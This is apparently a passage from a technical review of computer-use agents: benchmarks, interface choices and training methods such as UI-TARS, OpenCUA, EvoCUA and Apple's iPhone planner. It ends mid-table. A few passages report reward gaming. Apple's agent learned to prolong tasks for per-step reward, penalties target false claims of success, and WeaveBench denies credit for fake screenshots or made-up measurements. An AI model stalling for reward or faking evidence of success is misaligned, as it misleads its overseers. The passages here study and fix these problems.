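Letting agents write their own scripts tests their programming ability as well as their access to the computer. In *GUI vs. CLI*, Zhou, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the two. They built a set of 440 tasks for 18 applications by adapting existing desktop tasks and adding new ones where needed. Screen agents and command-line agents had the same goals, starting states and final checks. The screen agents could only click and type. The command-line agents could change things only through an existing set of commands for each application, and couldn't write their own scripts to edit files.

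| Model | Screen | Commands |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 59.1% | 24.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 49.1% | 25.2% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 55.9% | 24.3% |
| GPT-5.5 | – | 48.2% |
| GPT-5.5 with repaired commands | – | 69.3% |

All three models tested with both the screen and commands did at least 20 points worse with commands. Much of the problem was that the commands could satisfy only 37.6% of the conditions that the final checks tested. In the audio editor Audacity, for example, screen agents easily added a track of chapter labels, but the commands didn't reliably save one in the project file. Missing or faulty commands caused 94% of the 80 failed command-line attempts that the researchers examined.

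The researchers then had Codex repair the commands, using the checking scripts as a guide. GPT-5.5's score rose to 69.3%, above the best screen agent. They treat this score as an upper bound because developers wouldn't normally know in advance exactly what a user's task will require.

Among the screen agents, GPT-5.4 mostly failed by getting a sequence of operations wrong or stopping too early, and less often by not finding the right control. One task was to create a four-page diagram with named pages, labelled shapes and connecting lines. The command-line agents created it directly, but the screen agents ran out of steps with most of it missing. Written step-by-step directions hardly changed GPT-5.4's success rate on 176 tasks (59.7% without and 60.2% with), although it finished about a fifth faster with them.

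Spreadsheet tasks show why commands and code aren't interchangeable. GPT-5.5 passed only 41.7% of them even with the repaired commands, while GPT-5.4 passed 61.1% using the screen. But in CoAct-1, office programs benefited more from code than any other group, probably because CoAct-1's programmer could write whatever code a particular spreadsheet needed.

*OSWorld-MCP* makes it possible to compare a framework with its own planner when both have the same tools. These are the success rates with 50 steps, averaged over three runs:

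| Agent | Interface only | With ready-made functions | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| o3 | 12.8% | 25.2% | +12.4 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 13.3% | 27.2% | +13.9 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 40.1% | 43.3% | +3.2 |
| Agent S2.5 with o3 | 47.1% | 49.5% | +2.4 |

Agent S2.5 beat o3 alone by 34.3 points without the functions and by 24.3 points with them. Better tools can therefore replace part of what the framework does, but most of its advantage over o3 must have come from something else. The Jedi results suggest that much of it came from grounding.

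The functions helped most when an agent was bad at clicking. o3 gained 18 points on the 250 tasks where a function could save work and nothing on the rest. Code and grounding models therefore solve the same problem to some extent, because an agent that calls a function doesn't have to find the button.

The gains might be smaller with ordinary tools. OSWorld-MCP used o3 to write scripts that solved OSWorld tasks, then turned 72 of them into candidate functions. Reviewers removed the ones that were too specific, and the final set of 158 functions also draws on existing tools, but it probably still suits this benchmark unusually well. Offering more tools at once can also lower scores. Gemini's score with 15 steps fell from 20.5% to 15.5% when it could choose from all 158 functions instead of only those for the current application.

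### One model that does both

Code clearly raised the scores of 2025 agents, by amounts ranging from about 15 points for GPT-4o to less than 5 for Agent S3. CoAct-1 can't show whether an agent needs a framework to use code, because its developers added a programmer agent to an existing interface model instead of training one model to do both jobs.

In *ComputerRL*, Lai, Liu and colleagues (2025) trained one model, the 9-billion-parameter AutoGLM-OS-9B. At each step, it chooses between a mouse or keyboard action and a call to a function that operates the application. A language model wrote and tested these functions beforehand, using example tasks. On OSWorld-Verified, the September 2025 version scored 46.9% with 15 steps and 48.0% with 50.

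At 15 steps, that was the best verified result of any agent at the time, 7 points above CoAct-1, which used much larger models. At 50 steps, CoAct-1 led by 8 points. A single small model could thus combine clicks with function calls well enough to beat the frameworks when few steps were allowed, but it gained almost nothing from extra steps.

Part of its strength came from training, which a later comparison between end-to-end models would have to account for. But Lai and colleagues also tested the functions with GPT-4o, which they hadn't trained. GPT-4o's success rate rose from 11.2% to 26.2% without an orchestrator or separate programmer. It reached a similar 27.0% with Jedi, which is further evidence that functions and grounding models made up for the same weakness.

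By August 2026, single models that write code were near the top of OSWorld-Verified. Yutori reports a score of 85.3% for Navigator n2, a 27-billion-parameter model that can click, run shell commands and write short programs within the same task. Its developers trained it on when to switch between these methods. They cite analyses of two newer benchmarks, in which leading models sometimes persisted with an unsuitable method or alternated between methods without making progress. Navigator n2 scored higher than Pointer's framework with Claude Opus 4.7 (83.6%), but about 5 points lower than the leading framework, Intelligence-Indeed Agent.

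This is strong evidence that an agent can use code without a framework. It's weaker evidence that code is why n2 performed well, since Yutori gives no score for n2 with clicks alone, and Claude Fable 5 did about as well (86.0%) without coding actions.

Some general models can also mix methods without special training. *Hybrid Computer Use* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) let existing models use code, the screen, and a tool that reads and operates an application's controls through the accessibility tree. Each model chose among these itself, with no added planner or subagents. On OSWorld, Grok 4.7 scored 74.7%, Claude Opus 5.5 71.6%, Gemini 3.8 Flash 67.6% and GPT-5.4 65.6%. When they worked with the desktop, Claude used the screen for 94% of its calls, while GPT-5.4 used the accessibility tool for 80%.

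More options didn't guarantee a higher score. GPT-5.4 scored 65.6% on OSWorld-Verified with the extra options, but Yutori lists it at 75.0% in a more conventional set-up. Wang and colleagues later raised the 65.6% to 70.1% by refining the tools and instructions. The extra options did help a stronger model, Claude Opus 5, on OSWorld 2.0. Its average partial score (the share of a task's checkpoints it met) was 72.1%, compared with 68.3% in the official results, and its cost per task was a fifth lower.

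### Whether avoiding the interface should count

A fair objection to these scores is that a computer-use benchmark should measure whether an agent can use software, and an agent that edits a spreadsheet file with Python hasn't shown that it can use a spreadsheet program. When Wang and colleagues took away GPT-5.4's access to the screen, its OSWorld score was 66.1%, essentially unchanged. A high OSWorld score therefore doesn't establish that an agent can work from what it sees.

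This matters outside the benchmark because many programs can only be used through the screen. A company's web portal or a remote desktop may have no files or commands that an agent can reach. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, the best command-line agent passed 35.3% of web tasks, compared with 88.2% for the best screen agent.

The reply is that users want their photos renamed and don't care how. A person who knew how to write a loop to rename them would probably do so too. Yutori argues that models don't have to use interfaces designed for people, and OSWorld's scoring is consistent with this view because it checks only the final state.

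For someone choosing an agent for office work, the reply seems right to me only if the final check covers everything the user cares about. A script can put the right numbers in a spreadsheet but lose the formatting, which is why CoAct-1's programmer has explicit instructions to preserve fonts, colours and sizes.

*WeaveBench: A long-horizon, real-world benchmark for computer-use agents with hybrid interfaces* describes 114 tasks that each require both looking at a graphical interface and running commands or code. In one task, the agent must examine the shape of a trace in a monitoring tool and then correct a timeout from the command line. An AI judge reviews the whole attempt and gives no credit for shortcuts such as fake screenshots or made-up measurements. Navigator n2 scored 70.3% on these tasks, 15 points lower than on OSWorld-Verified.

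## UI-TARS, OpenCUA and EvoCUA: training one model to do everything

Single models have learned to point and write code, the two skills that frameworks once added from outside. They had to learn these skills from examples, which were scarce at the start of 2025. People publish a lot of text, but hardly anyone records how they use a spreadsheet click by click, let alone why they made each click. If this shortage held end-to-end agents back, better data should raise their scores without changing the design.

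### Recordings that nobody had made

When Qin and colleagues built UI-TARS, they listed the open data they could find:

| Platform | Labelled screen elements | Recordings of multi-step tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Web | 14.8 million | 6,400 |
| Phone | 2.5 million | 145,000 |
| Desktop | 1.1 million | 0 |

Software can collect element labels in bulk, but recordings require a person to work toward a goal. This helps explain why good grounding models arrived before good end-to-end agents. A framework could combine a grounding model with a general planner trained on ordinary text, without using any recordings.

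Qin and colleagues nevertheless expected frameworks to be temporary. They describe four stages of development: agents that follow fixed rules, frameworks, native agents, and agents that set their own tasks and keep learning, which are still to come. Their main argument is that a framework keeps much of its knowledge of how to do a job in prompts and scripts, so when it fails, a developer rewrites a prompt and the underlying model learns nothing. When a native agent fails, the developer can turn the failure into a training example, and what the model learns about menus in one program may help in another.

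The contrast is a little too sharp, since developers can also train the models inside a framework, together or separately. Qin and colleagues also concede that native agents at the time often fell short in practice. They give two main causes, the difficulty of graphical interfaces and the lack of suitable data.

### UI-TARS and corrected mistakes

UI-TARS started from Alibaba's Qwen2-VL and was trained on about 50 billion tokens. The perception data taught the model to describe single elements and whole screens, answer questions about them, and say what had changed between two screenshots. Other examples paired an element's description with its coordinates. For longer tasks, the team combined open recordings with its own desktop recordings and added 6 million illustrated software tutorials filtered from web data.

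The recordings contained actions but not the reasons for them. The team first had a model write a thought for each step while it could see the correct action. But a model can justify almost any click after the fact, so for a second batch, an early version of UI-TARS proposed several thoughts and actions without seeing the recorded action. The team kept a thought only if it led to that action.

Careful annotators also make few mistakes, so a model that copies them never learns how to recover from one. The team therefore ran UI-TARS on hundreds of virtual machines and asked annotators to find its errors. For each error, the annotators labelled the action the agent should have taken and the action it should take next to recover. For example, if the agent had closed a web page it meant to bookmark, it should next reopen the page.

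The last phase, direct preference optimization, uses the mistake and its correction as a pair. Let $a$ be the mistaken action in situation $s$, $a'$ the corrected one, $\pi_0$ the model before this phase and $\pi$ the model during it. Training reduces

$$-\log \sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(a'\mid s)}{\pi_0(a'\mid s)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_0(a\mid s)}\right)$$

where $\sigma$ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, and $\beta$ sets how strongly the pair counts. Before any change both ratios are 1 and the loss is 0.69. If training doubles the probability of the correction and halves that of the mistake, the loss falls to 0.22 (with $\beta$ at 1).

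The paper reports the effect on OSWorld of this phase only, so the contributions of the tutorials and the perception data are unknown. On the original tasks, with up to 15 steps per task, this phase raised the 72-billion-parameter model from 18.8% to 22.7% and the 7-billion-parameter model from 17.7% to 18.7%. The earlier version had already learned to imitate the corrections, so these gains come from contrasting the corrections with the mistakes.

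With 50 steps, UI-TARS-72B scored 24.6%, ahead of every framework in the paper's comparison. The best of those frameworks, GPT-4o with the grounding model Aguvis-72B, scored 17.0%. About three months later, Agent S2, which used UI-TARS as one of its components, overtook it.

### OpenCUA: recording people, then adding reasons

To collect the missing desktop recordings, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *OpenCUA*, wrote a program that runs in the background on an annotator's own computer. It captures screen video, mouse and keyboard signals, and the accessibility tree. A single task can produce thousands of raw events, which the program merges into clicks, drags, scrolls and typed text.

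The software also pairs each action with a screenshot. For a click, it uses a frame from before the pointer began to move, because a screenshot taken at the moment of the click would show the pointer already on the button and reveal where to click.

The resulting dataset has 22,625 tasks on Windows, macOS and Ubuntu, covering more than 140 applications and 190 websites, with an average of 18.6 steps. It took six months and about $32,000, including the cost of writing the reasons, or roughly $1.40 per task. At that price, desktop recordings were probably scarce because few people had tried to collect them, more than because they were expensive. (Some of the OpenCUA models also trained on further Ubuntu recordings from the company Moonshot AI, most of which remain private.)

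Training on about 27,000 recordings of actions, without the reasons for them, gave a success rate of 4.4%. Training on the same number of recordings with the full recipe gave 18.5%.

Most of that recipe is reasoning written by Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Claude compares the screenshots before and after each action and judges whether the step was correct and necessary. The model isn't trained to reproduce the bad steps, but they stay in the history, so it sees a mistake followed by a thought that identifies it. Claude also writes the thought behind each good step, using a red marker and an enlarged crop that show where the person clicked.

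In a smaller experiment with 17,000 recordings, a model trained on reflective reasoning scored 15.3%, against 11.5% for one trained on shorter reasoning without reflection. Even the shorter reasoning did much better than actions alone, so most of the improvement probably came from including written reasons at all. Mixing three levels of detail also helped, with a score of 18.5% compared with 13.1% for training on only the middle level.

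Training on more recordings also raised scores. A 7-billion-parameter model scored 9.8% when trained on 7,000 Ubuntu recordings, and 18.5% when trained on 10,000 from Ubuntu and 17,000 from Windows and macOS. Wang and colleagues present this as evidence that recordings from other systems help on Ubuntu, which is probably right, although the larger set also had 3,000 more Ubuntu recordings.

The strongest support for the data explanation comes from comparing models before and after training, here on OSWorld-Verified with 100 steps:

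| Starting model | Before training | After OpenCUA training |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi-VL-A3B | 10.3% | 17.7% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 3.9% | 34.8% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 5.0% | 45.0% |

None of these models gained a separate planner, checker or grounding model. They also improved at much more than pointing. Before training, Qwen2.5-VL-32B scored 46.5% on the grounding test OSWorld-G, and a small OpenCUA model built on Qwen2-VL-7B scored about the same, at 45.7%. Yet the small model completed 23.1% of the tasks in OSWorld-Verified, almost six times as many as Qwen2.5-VL-32B. It had mainly learned from the recordings how to get through a task.

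It's harder to say how much model size matters, because the 72-billion-parameter version was also trained on more data than the 32-billion one, including 8,000 rollouts by the framework o3 with Jedi. The best open end-to-end model of 2025 was therefore trained partly to imitate a framework, and it scored six points lower than that framework.

### UI-TARS-2: rewards for finishing the task

Recordings of people cover only the situations people reach, and an agent gets into others, often by making mistakes a person wouldn't. Reinforcement learning addresses this by letting the agent learn from its own attempts at whole tasks. ByteDance's *UI-TARS-2 Technical Report* (2025) applies the method to a much larger model, with 230 billion parameters, of which 23 billion are active at a time.

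ByteDance still needed recordings to start from. Annotators spoke their thoughts aloud as they worked, because a pilot study had found it nearly impossible to reconstruct their reasoning afterwards. OpenCUA did well with reasons that Claude wrote later. Both findings can be true if a plausible reason teaches the model something even when it isn't what the person was thinking. Other annotators supervised the agent live, accepting its proposed action or replacing it with a better one, so their corrections covered situations that the current model got into.

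During reinforcement learning, the reward mostly depends on the final outcome. If a successful attempt took 40 actions, the training procedure has to work out which of them helped. A second model, the value model, estimates how well the attempt is likely to end from each point. The difference between the result and this estimate is, roughly, the advantage $A_t$. If the value model gives a 30% chance of success and the attempt succeeds, the advantage is about +0.7. If it fails, the advantage is about −0.3. Training then increases

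$$\min\left(\rho_t A_t,\; \text{clip}(\rho_t,\, 1-\varepsilon_{low},\, 1+\varepsilon_{high})\, A_t\right)$$

where $\rho_t$ is the new probability of the agent's output divided by the old one. The clip keeps one lucky attempt from changing the model too much. ByteDance found that this method, PPO, gave higher and steadier rewards than comparing attempts within a group, the approach that GTA1 used for single clicks.

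Rewards can be based on scores in games and on known answers in search questions, but the ordinary tasks that ByteDance generated for 690 websites had neither. ByteDance therefore used UI-TARS-2 itself to judge these attempts from the text history and the last five screenshots. On 300 attempts that people had labelled, its judgments had an F1 score of 83.8 (a measure that combines missed successes and false alarms), and it accepted failed attempts as successes somewhat too often.

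ByteDance argues that this did little harm because a failed attempt still contains many correct steps. Scores on separate benchmarks rose, which supports the argument. But an agent that judges its own work may miss the same kind of mistake when judging as it does when acting, and more training wouldn't correct that.

| Benchmark | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Online-Mind2Web (websites) | 83.7% | 88.2% |
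| OSWorld | 43.0% | 47.5% |
| AndroidWorld | 64.6% | 73.3% |

Most of the training tasks outside games took place in a browser, so the desktop and phone gains suggest that the skills transferred. The OSWorld gain is 4.5 points, slightly more than two equally good agents might differ by chance. (The report's figure of "nearly 10.5%" is the relative improvement.)

Reinforcement learning on every kind of task at once was unstable and took too much compute, so ByteDance trained separate copies of the model for browsing, general web use, games and tool use. It then combined them into a single model by taking a weighted average of their parameters. On tasks that needed several skills, the merged model did almost as well as the best specialist in each skill.

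### EvoCUA: generated tasks with automatic checks

People wrote or checked much of the data for the earlier models. *EvoCUA* (Xue, Peng and colleagues, 2026), a project led by the Chinese delivery company Meituan, automated most of this work. A model generates a task, such as editing a sales spreadsheet, along with a correct result and a program that checks for it. The system runs the program in a virtual machine and returns any errors to the model, which tries again until the program works.

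A reference agent then attempts each task. The team compares the program's results with a reward model's and inspects by hand the cases where the two differ widely. This produced tens of thousands of tasks, each with the kind of check that OSWorld uses.

Training begins with only about 1,000 good attempts, because a longer initial phase made the model harder to improve later. The model then tries the generated tasks repeatedly, with more attempts on those it sometimes passes, and learns from its successes after a judge removes the redundant steps. Finally, the team compares failed attempts with successful ones to find the first step where they differ. The preference method from UI-TARS trains the model to favour the better action at that step, and to stop and reflect at the next step if it has already gone wrong.

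Xue and colleagues measured each stage on Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, the starting point for their main model, and then repeated most of them on OpenCUA-72B:

| Stage | Gain from Qwen3-VL-32B (points) | Gain from OpenCUA-72B (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Redefined actions | 4.84 | – |
| First 1,000 or so attempts | 2.62 | 2.14 |
| Learning from successes | 3.13 | 3.69 |
| Contrasting successes with failures | 3.21 | 3.02 |
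| A second round of both | 1.90 | 1.82 |
| Total | 15.70 | 10.67 |

The largest single gain came from redefining the agent's actions and had little to do with scarce data. The new actions let the agent, for instance, hold down Shift while clicking to select several items. Without such actions, some spreadsheet tasks are effectively impossible, however good the model is. OpenCUA-72B could already do this, so it did not need that stage.

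The other stages added 10.9 points to one model and 10.7 to the other. Each gain is small enough to be chance on its own, but chance is unlikely to produce the same pattern on two different models. OpenCUA-72B had already learned from tens of thousands of recordings, so this is good evidence that a model can learn more from its own checked attempts than from recordings alone.

Adding more data brings diminishing returns, though. In a separate experiment on an early version of OpenCUA-72B, learning from successes added 2.6 points with 20,000 samples, 6.8 with 226,000 and 8.1 with a million. Xue and colleagues attribute this to noise in the data and to attempts by earlier versions of the model, which no longer match its behaviour. The approach also needs a lot of computing, which is a different burden from OpenCUA's. The team's experiments used more than a million accelerator hours.

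### From 27% to 80%

These are the scores on OSWorld-Verified:

| Model | Date | Starting model | Step budget | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UI-TARS-72B | January 2025 | Qwen2-VL-72B | 100 | 27.1% |
| OpenCUA-72B | October 2025 | Qwen2.5-VL-72B | 100 | 45.0% |
| UI-TARS-2 | September 2025 | Seed-thinking-1.6 | 100 | 53.1% |
| EvoCUA-32B | January 2026 | Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking | 50 | 56.7% |
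| Holo3-35B-A3B | April 2026 | Qwen3.5-35B-A3B | 100 | 80.4% |

EvoCUA's smaller step budget doesn't change the ranking, since UI-TARS-72B scored 25.8% and OpenCUA-72B 44.9% with 50 steps. The UI-TARS-2 figure comes from Xue and colleagues' comparison, while ByteDance's own report gives 47.5%. The 5.6-point difference may reflect a later version or a different set-up, and it is larger than the measured effect of reinforcement learning.

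The rise came from better starting models as well as the training described above. Qwen2.5-VL-72B scored 5.0% before OpenCUA's developers trained it, and the specialised training added 40 points. Qwen3-VL-32B-Thinking, with fewer than half as many parameters, scored 41.0% before Meituan trained it, and the training added about 16 points.

Alibaba may have included computer-use data in Qwen3-VL's general training. The data explanation would then still hold, with the data added earlier in training. But better vision and reasoning could also have produced some of the improvement, and none of these papers separates the two effects.

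Holo3 has the highest score but the least documentation. Its French developer, H Company, says in the model card *Holo3 35B A3B* that training combined open datasets, many synthetic attempts and human-annotated samples. *Introducing Holo4* adds that people and models wrote the instructions for the synthetic data, and that the company used programs to extend the data beyond familiar cases. The company's glossary for the model also lists supervised fine-tuning and reinforcement learning. According to Plushcap, which summarises company posts, Holo3's tasks came partly from simulated business systems with automatic checks, much like EvoCUA's.

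These disclosures are consistent with the data explanation but don't test it. They don't include the size of Holo3's dataset, the effect of each stage or the starting model's score, so nobody outside the company can tell how many of the 80 points came from its own data. The company reports a score of 77.8% for the model, which is within run-to-run noise of the leaderboard score.

Model size is unlikely to explain the difference. As its name indicates, Holo3-35B-A3B has about 3 billion active parameters, and H Company's 122-billion-parameter version scored only 1.1 points more. The amount of specialised data may not be the main cause either. The company trained a related model, Holotron 3 Nano, on 52 billion tokens of proprietary data, about as much as UI-TARS used in January 2025. If Holo3 had a similar amount, the difference comes from the kind of data and the starting model.

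### Unfamiliar software

A model that learns from examples should do best on what its examples cover, and several results show this. Wang and colleagues found that OpenCUA models trained on Ubuntu recordings did better on the Ubuntu-based OSWorld, while those trained on Windows and macOS recordings did better on WindowsAgentArena.

Holo3 shows a larger difference. It scored 80.4% on the desktop benchmark OSWorld-Verified, 27 points above UI-TARS-2, but 67% on the phone benchmark AndroidWorld, where UI-TARS-2 scored 73.3%. H Company's *Holo3.1* acknowledges that strong performance in one setting doesn't necessarily carry over to another, such as phones or an unfamiliar harness. The updated model reached 79.3% on AndroidWorld, so more suitable training apparently fixed much of the problem, but a user with unusual software can't count on a developer having trained a model for it.

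Written reasoning seems to help where training data is missing. Qin and colleagues tested UI-TARS-7B with and without writing a thought before each action. On three benchmarks with related training data, it did slightly better without thoughts when it had one try per step. On AndroidWorld, for which it had no training data, it did much better with thoughts.

Small changes to a familiar screen can determine whether a model completes a task. Wang and colleagues ran a small OpenCUA model 16 times with random sampling turned off, so that only details such as the system date differed. It solved 20.1% of tasks in a single run but 38.6% in at least one of the 16, so it could clearly do many of the tasks it failed in any one run.

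### Help from stronger models

All of these projects built on existing work, and the smaller models relied heavily on larger ones. OpenCUA used Claude and o3. EvoCUA's first examples came from Qwen3-VL and OpenCUA, and a general vision model wrote EvoCUA's tasks and checks. If training depends on the same strong general models that frameworks use, this weakens the claim that trained models are replacing those frameworks.

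Dependence on other models doesn't necessarily limit performance to their level. With 50 steps, OpenCUA-72B scored 19 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet had on the original version of OSWorld. The test versions differ, but that probably doesn't explain the whole gap. The 8.1-point gain from a million samples came without the initial set of prepared examples, so the model was learning mostly from its own successes, although another model had written the tasks.

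The old shortage may already be giving way to a shortage of examples that include code as well as clicks. OpenCUA's recordings consist of clicks and keystrokes, and its developers note that annotators may not have known the fastest method, such as a shortcut or a script. *OpenGCUA* (2026) describes a shift from agents that only click to models that also run code and choose when to use each, which click recordings can teach only in part.

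### Practice that resembles the test

A generated spreadsheet task with an automatic check closely resembles an OSWorld task, so some of EvoCUA's progress could be specific to that benchmark. Xue and colleagues took more care than most to guard against this. They removed generated instructions that meant the same as a benchmark task, tasks in certain areas with identical starting set-ups, and checks that overlapped with the benchmark's. Wang and colleagues also kept OSWorld tasks out of their recordings.

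These filters catch copies but leave in tasks that use the same programs in the same way. Neither team reports how scores change without the filters, or when the training data leaves out the programs in the test. UI-TARS-2 offers the best indirect evidence that training can transfer, because its OSWorld score rose even though its practice was mostly in a browser. Xue and colleagues test EvoCUA on only one live benchmark, OSWorld.

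Results on tests of other abilities are mixed. EvoCUA-32B gained almost 16 points on OSWorld-Verified but fell from 57.1% to 49.8% on ScreenSpot-Pro, a pointing test, and from 78.1% to 68.1% on MMMU, a test of college-level questions with images. Xue and colleagues attribute the losses mainly to general training data that lacked the written reasoning the starting model had been trained to produce. That data was a better match for OpenCUA-72B, which improved from 60.8% to 63.2% on ScreenSpot-Pro after the same kind of training and lost only 1.5 points on MMMU.

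## CODA and Apple's iOS agent: whether planning and grounding should be trained apart

EvoCUA's training made a 32-billion-parameter model much better at finishing tasks but worse at pointing. Some developers think such trade-offs come with the end-to-end design. In their view, planning and grounding are different kinds of learning problem, and one network trained on both will do each less well. If so, better data alone won't close the gap. The argument has three premises:

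1. Grounding is close to a fixed mapping. A description and a screenshot determine where to click, so a model can learn the skill from labelled examples.
2. Planning is open-ended. An agent has to try things, go wrong and recover, which it learns best by reinforcement learning on its own attempts.
3. Training one network on both wastes computation on a skill that is already good enough, or makes the two skills interfere.

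In *Online Dense Reinforcement Learning with Planning-Grounding Agent for UI Navigation*, Duan, Gatmiry and colleagues (2026) give the fullest version of this argument to justify the design of an iPhone agent from Apple. Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *CODA*, argued for a similar design by analogy with the brain, where the cerebrum keeps adapting while the mature cerebellum supplies stable motor skills. The analogy isn't evidence about how neural networks learn, though it may have inspired a good design.

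### CODA: practice for the planner only

CODA's planner is Qwen2.5-VL-32B, a general model. Its executor is UI-TARS-1.5-7B, an end-to-end model that here carries out the planner's plan. The executor also receives the history and the last two screenshots, so it has more context than Co-EPG's grounding model, which receives only the current screenshot and the plan.

Sun and colleagues trained the planner on four scientific programs from the ScienceBoard benchmark. At each step, the planner writes several plans and the frozen executor turns each into an action. The reward compares that action with one from an earlier attempt that judge models had accepted. A plan gets 1 point if it leads to the right type of action, such as a click, and up to 1 more if the details, such as the coordinates, are close. Training then updates only the planner, favouring the better plans in each group, much as GTA1's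 training favoured the better clicks.

This produced a specialist planner for each of the four programs. The specialists then generated new attempts, and a fresh copy of Qwen2.5-VL-32B was trained to imitate about 770 of the attempts that the judges accepted.

| Agent | Average success rate | Solved at least once in eight attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 7.6% | 19.5% |
| UI-TARS-1.5-7B | 5.1% | 15.4% |
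| CODA, four specialist planners | 14.4% | 32.1% |
| CODA, one general planner | 21.0% | 40.0% |

The final planner scored almost three times as high as the model it started from, so a planner can learn a lot while its executor stays fixed. It's less clear how much of the gain came from practice, because the results don't include the untrained planner paired with the executor. Almost half of the gain, the step from 14.4% to 21.0%, also came from imitation, although the attempts it imitated came from planners trained by reinforcement learning.

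Sun and colleagues also say that training a full end-to-end agent would need far more data, but they didn't train one for comparison. They found that reinforcement learning on all four programs at once worked worse than training specialists, even though the executor wasn't being trained. A conflict between planning and grounding can't have caused that result, which complicates the interference argument.

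### Apple's agent: practice on live iPhone apps

Apple's 8-billion-parameter planner started from Qwen3-VL-8B. At each step, it writes the next action in words and lists what remains to be done. A frozen 3-billion-parameter grounding model turns that action into a tap or text entry at exact coordinates. The grounding model can express a swipe only as a direction, so Gemini 3.5 Flash handles swipes.

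The planner was first trained on recordings of people, with reasoning added by Gemini. It then trained in real apps on up to 512 virtual iPhones at once. Gemini 3.5 Flash scored each step, giving 1 point for real progress, 0 for a failed step and −2 for continuing after the task was done. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the whole attempt, giving 2 points for completing the task and reporting that it was complete, and −1 for falsely reporting success.

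Rewarding every step can backfire. In an earlier run, each good step earned 1 point and finishing earned 10. A task finished in eight good steps was therefore worth 18 points, while an agent that kept taking plausible steps up to the limit of 30 could earn 30 without finishing. Duan and colleagues report that this taught the agent to prolong its attempts. In the final version, a step reward $r_k$ loses half its value with each step into the future, while the reward for the whole task, $R_T$, keeps its full value. Apple's training uses a value model, as UI-TARS-2's did. From state $s_t$, it learns to predict

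$$V(s_t) = \mathbb{E}\left[R_T + \sum_{k=t}^{T}\left(\tfrac{1}{2}\right)^{k-t} r_k\right]$$

The sum can never exceed 2, the reward for finishing, so stalling no longer pays.

The team also tried a variant called GiGPPO, in which the value model looks up the most similar screen from another attempt at the same task and takes into account how that attempt went.

| Agent | UINavBench (real iPhone apps) | iOSWorld (invented iPhone apps) | AndroidWorld |
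|---|---|---|---|
| Apple's planner, imitation only | 16.7% | 4.5% | 4.7% |
| With practice, final reward only | 21.6% | 7.5% | 19.8% |
| With practice, both rewards | 32.4% | 2.3% | 32.8% |
| With practice, both rewards and GiGPPO | 28.4% | 9.8% | 31.9% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro as planner | 32.4% | 39.5% | 60.8% |
| UI-TARS-72B, end-to-end | 11.0% | – | 46.6% |

On real iPhone apps, practice almost doubled the score and brought a small planner level with Gemini 3.1 Pro. This is good evidence that planning benefits from trial and error. On iOSWorld's 133 tasks, the planner solved six before practice and three after training with both rewards. The GiGPPO version solved 13. The agent made a sevenfold gain on AndroidWorld, but Android wasn't entirely new to it, because its imitation data included Android recordings.

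UI-TARS-72B, the only end-to-end agent in the comparison, did much worse than Apple's agent on iPhone apps and much better on Android, for which it had specific training. The difference is probably due more to training data than to design.

Duan and colleagues say that training planning and grounding separately gets the best performance from each, but they don't report results for a jointly trained version. They also don't measure how much computation the separation saves. The saving may be modest, because Sun and colleagues found that running the software was the slowest part of CODA's pipeline, and an agent has to do that during practice whether or not its grounding is also being trained.

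### How fixed the mapping is

Apple's appendix compares three grounding set-ups, all using the planner as it was before reinforcement learning. On UINavBench, the mixture used in training (the small model, with Gemini for swipes) scored 16.7% and Gemini alone scored 14.7%. On iOSWorld, Gemini alone scored 4.5% (six tasks), the small model alone 3.0% (four) and the mixture 1.5% (two). These differences are too small to rank the set-ups. Duan and colleagues nevertheless chose Gemini for iOSWorld based on these results, then extended that choice to AndroidWorld without reporting a test there.

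Apple's researchers switched from the small model to a large general one for AndroidWorld because they expected the small model to struggle with apps that looked different from those in its training data. It was over 90% accurate on held-out iPhone screens, but the labelled examples had apparently taught it to handle only familiar kinds of screen. Apple's AndroidWorld result therefore relies on the large model for all grounding, which weakens the case for separating planning and grounding as a way to save compute.

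Labelled examples may not be the best way to train grounding either, since GTA1's developers chose reinforcement learning instead. Some grounding also requires reasoning. *GUI-Perturbed* (2026) tests models on instructions that identify a target by its position relative to another element. Models struggled with these instructions when they didn't reason explicitly, and reasoning beforehand helped two of the three tested. The mapping is close to fixed when the planner names a visible button in a familiar app, but less fixed in other cases.

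### Two models against one

Co-EPG provides the most direct comparison on graphical interfaces. Zhao and colleagues train a planner and a grounding model in alternation, both starting from the same general model. In each round:

- Both models learn from a set of plans that grounding models have successfully followed.
- The planner practises by reinforcement learning. A plan earns a reward if grounding models can use it to find the right element, provided the type of action and any text to enter are also correct.
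- The improved models help to write and check the plans for the next round.

The results below are the percentages of steps that the agents got right on recorded tasks, so they don't show how many whole tasks the agents would finish.

| Round | Web, 7B models | Web, 3B models | Android, 7B models | Android, 3B models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53.5% | 46.6% | 79.0% | 75.8% |
| 2 | 55.0% | 48.8% | 80.9% | 79.0% |
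| 3 | 58.4% | 51.4% | 83.1% | 81.8% |

An end-to-end version scored 50.1% on the web tasks, 3.4 points below what the 7-billion-parameter pair scored after one round of reinforcement learning. The end-to-end model had only been fine-tuned, so it is fairer to compare it with the pair before reinforcement learning, which scored 52.6%, 2.5 points higher. The pair also has twice as many parameters in total, which might account for some of that gap.

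Two further rounds added 4.9 points, more than the split itself did. The last 1.9 of those points appeared only when two larger Qwen models judged the plans alongside Co-EPG's own grounding model. With the grounding model as the only judge, the final score was 56.5%, the same as in the third round without reinforcement learning.

Co-EPG is better evidence for using two networks than for training them separately, because each model learns from the other. In one example, the planner described a target as the "miles input field", and the grounding model missed it. After another round of training, the planner quoted the label on the screen, "MILES FROM LOCATION", and the grounding model found it. CODA's training is also linked, to a lesser extent: the executor is frozen, but the planner's reward depends on what the executor does with its plan.

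The clearest result in the other direction comes from text tasks, such as household simulations and word games. Lu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *PilotRL*, trained a single model in three stages: first to follow plans, then to write them, and finally to do both together. They compared it with a separate planner and executor built from the same starting model:

| Starting model | One model | Separate planner and executor |
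|---|---|---|
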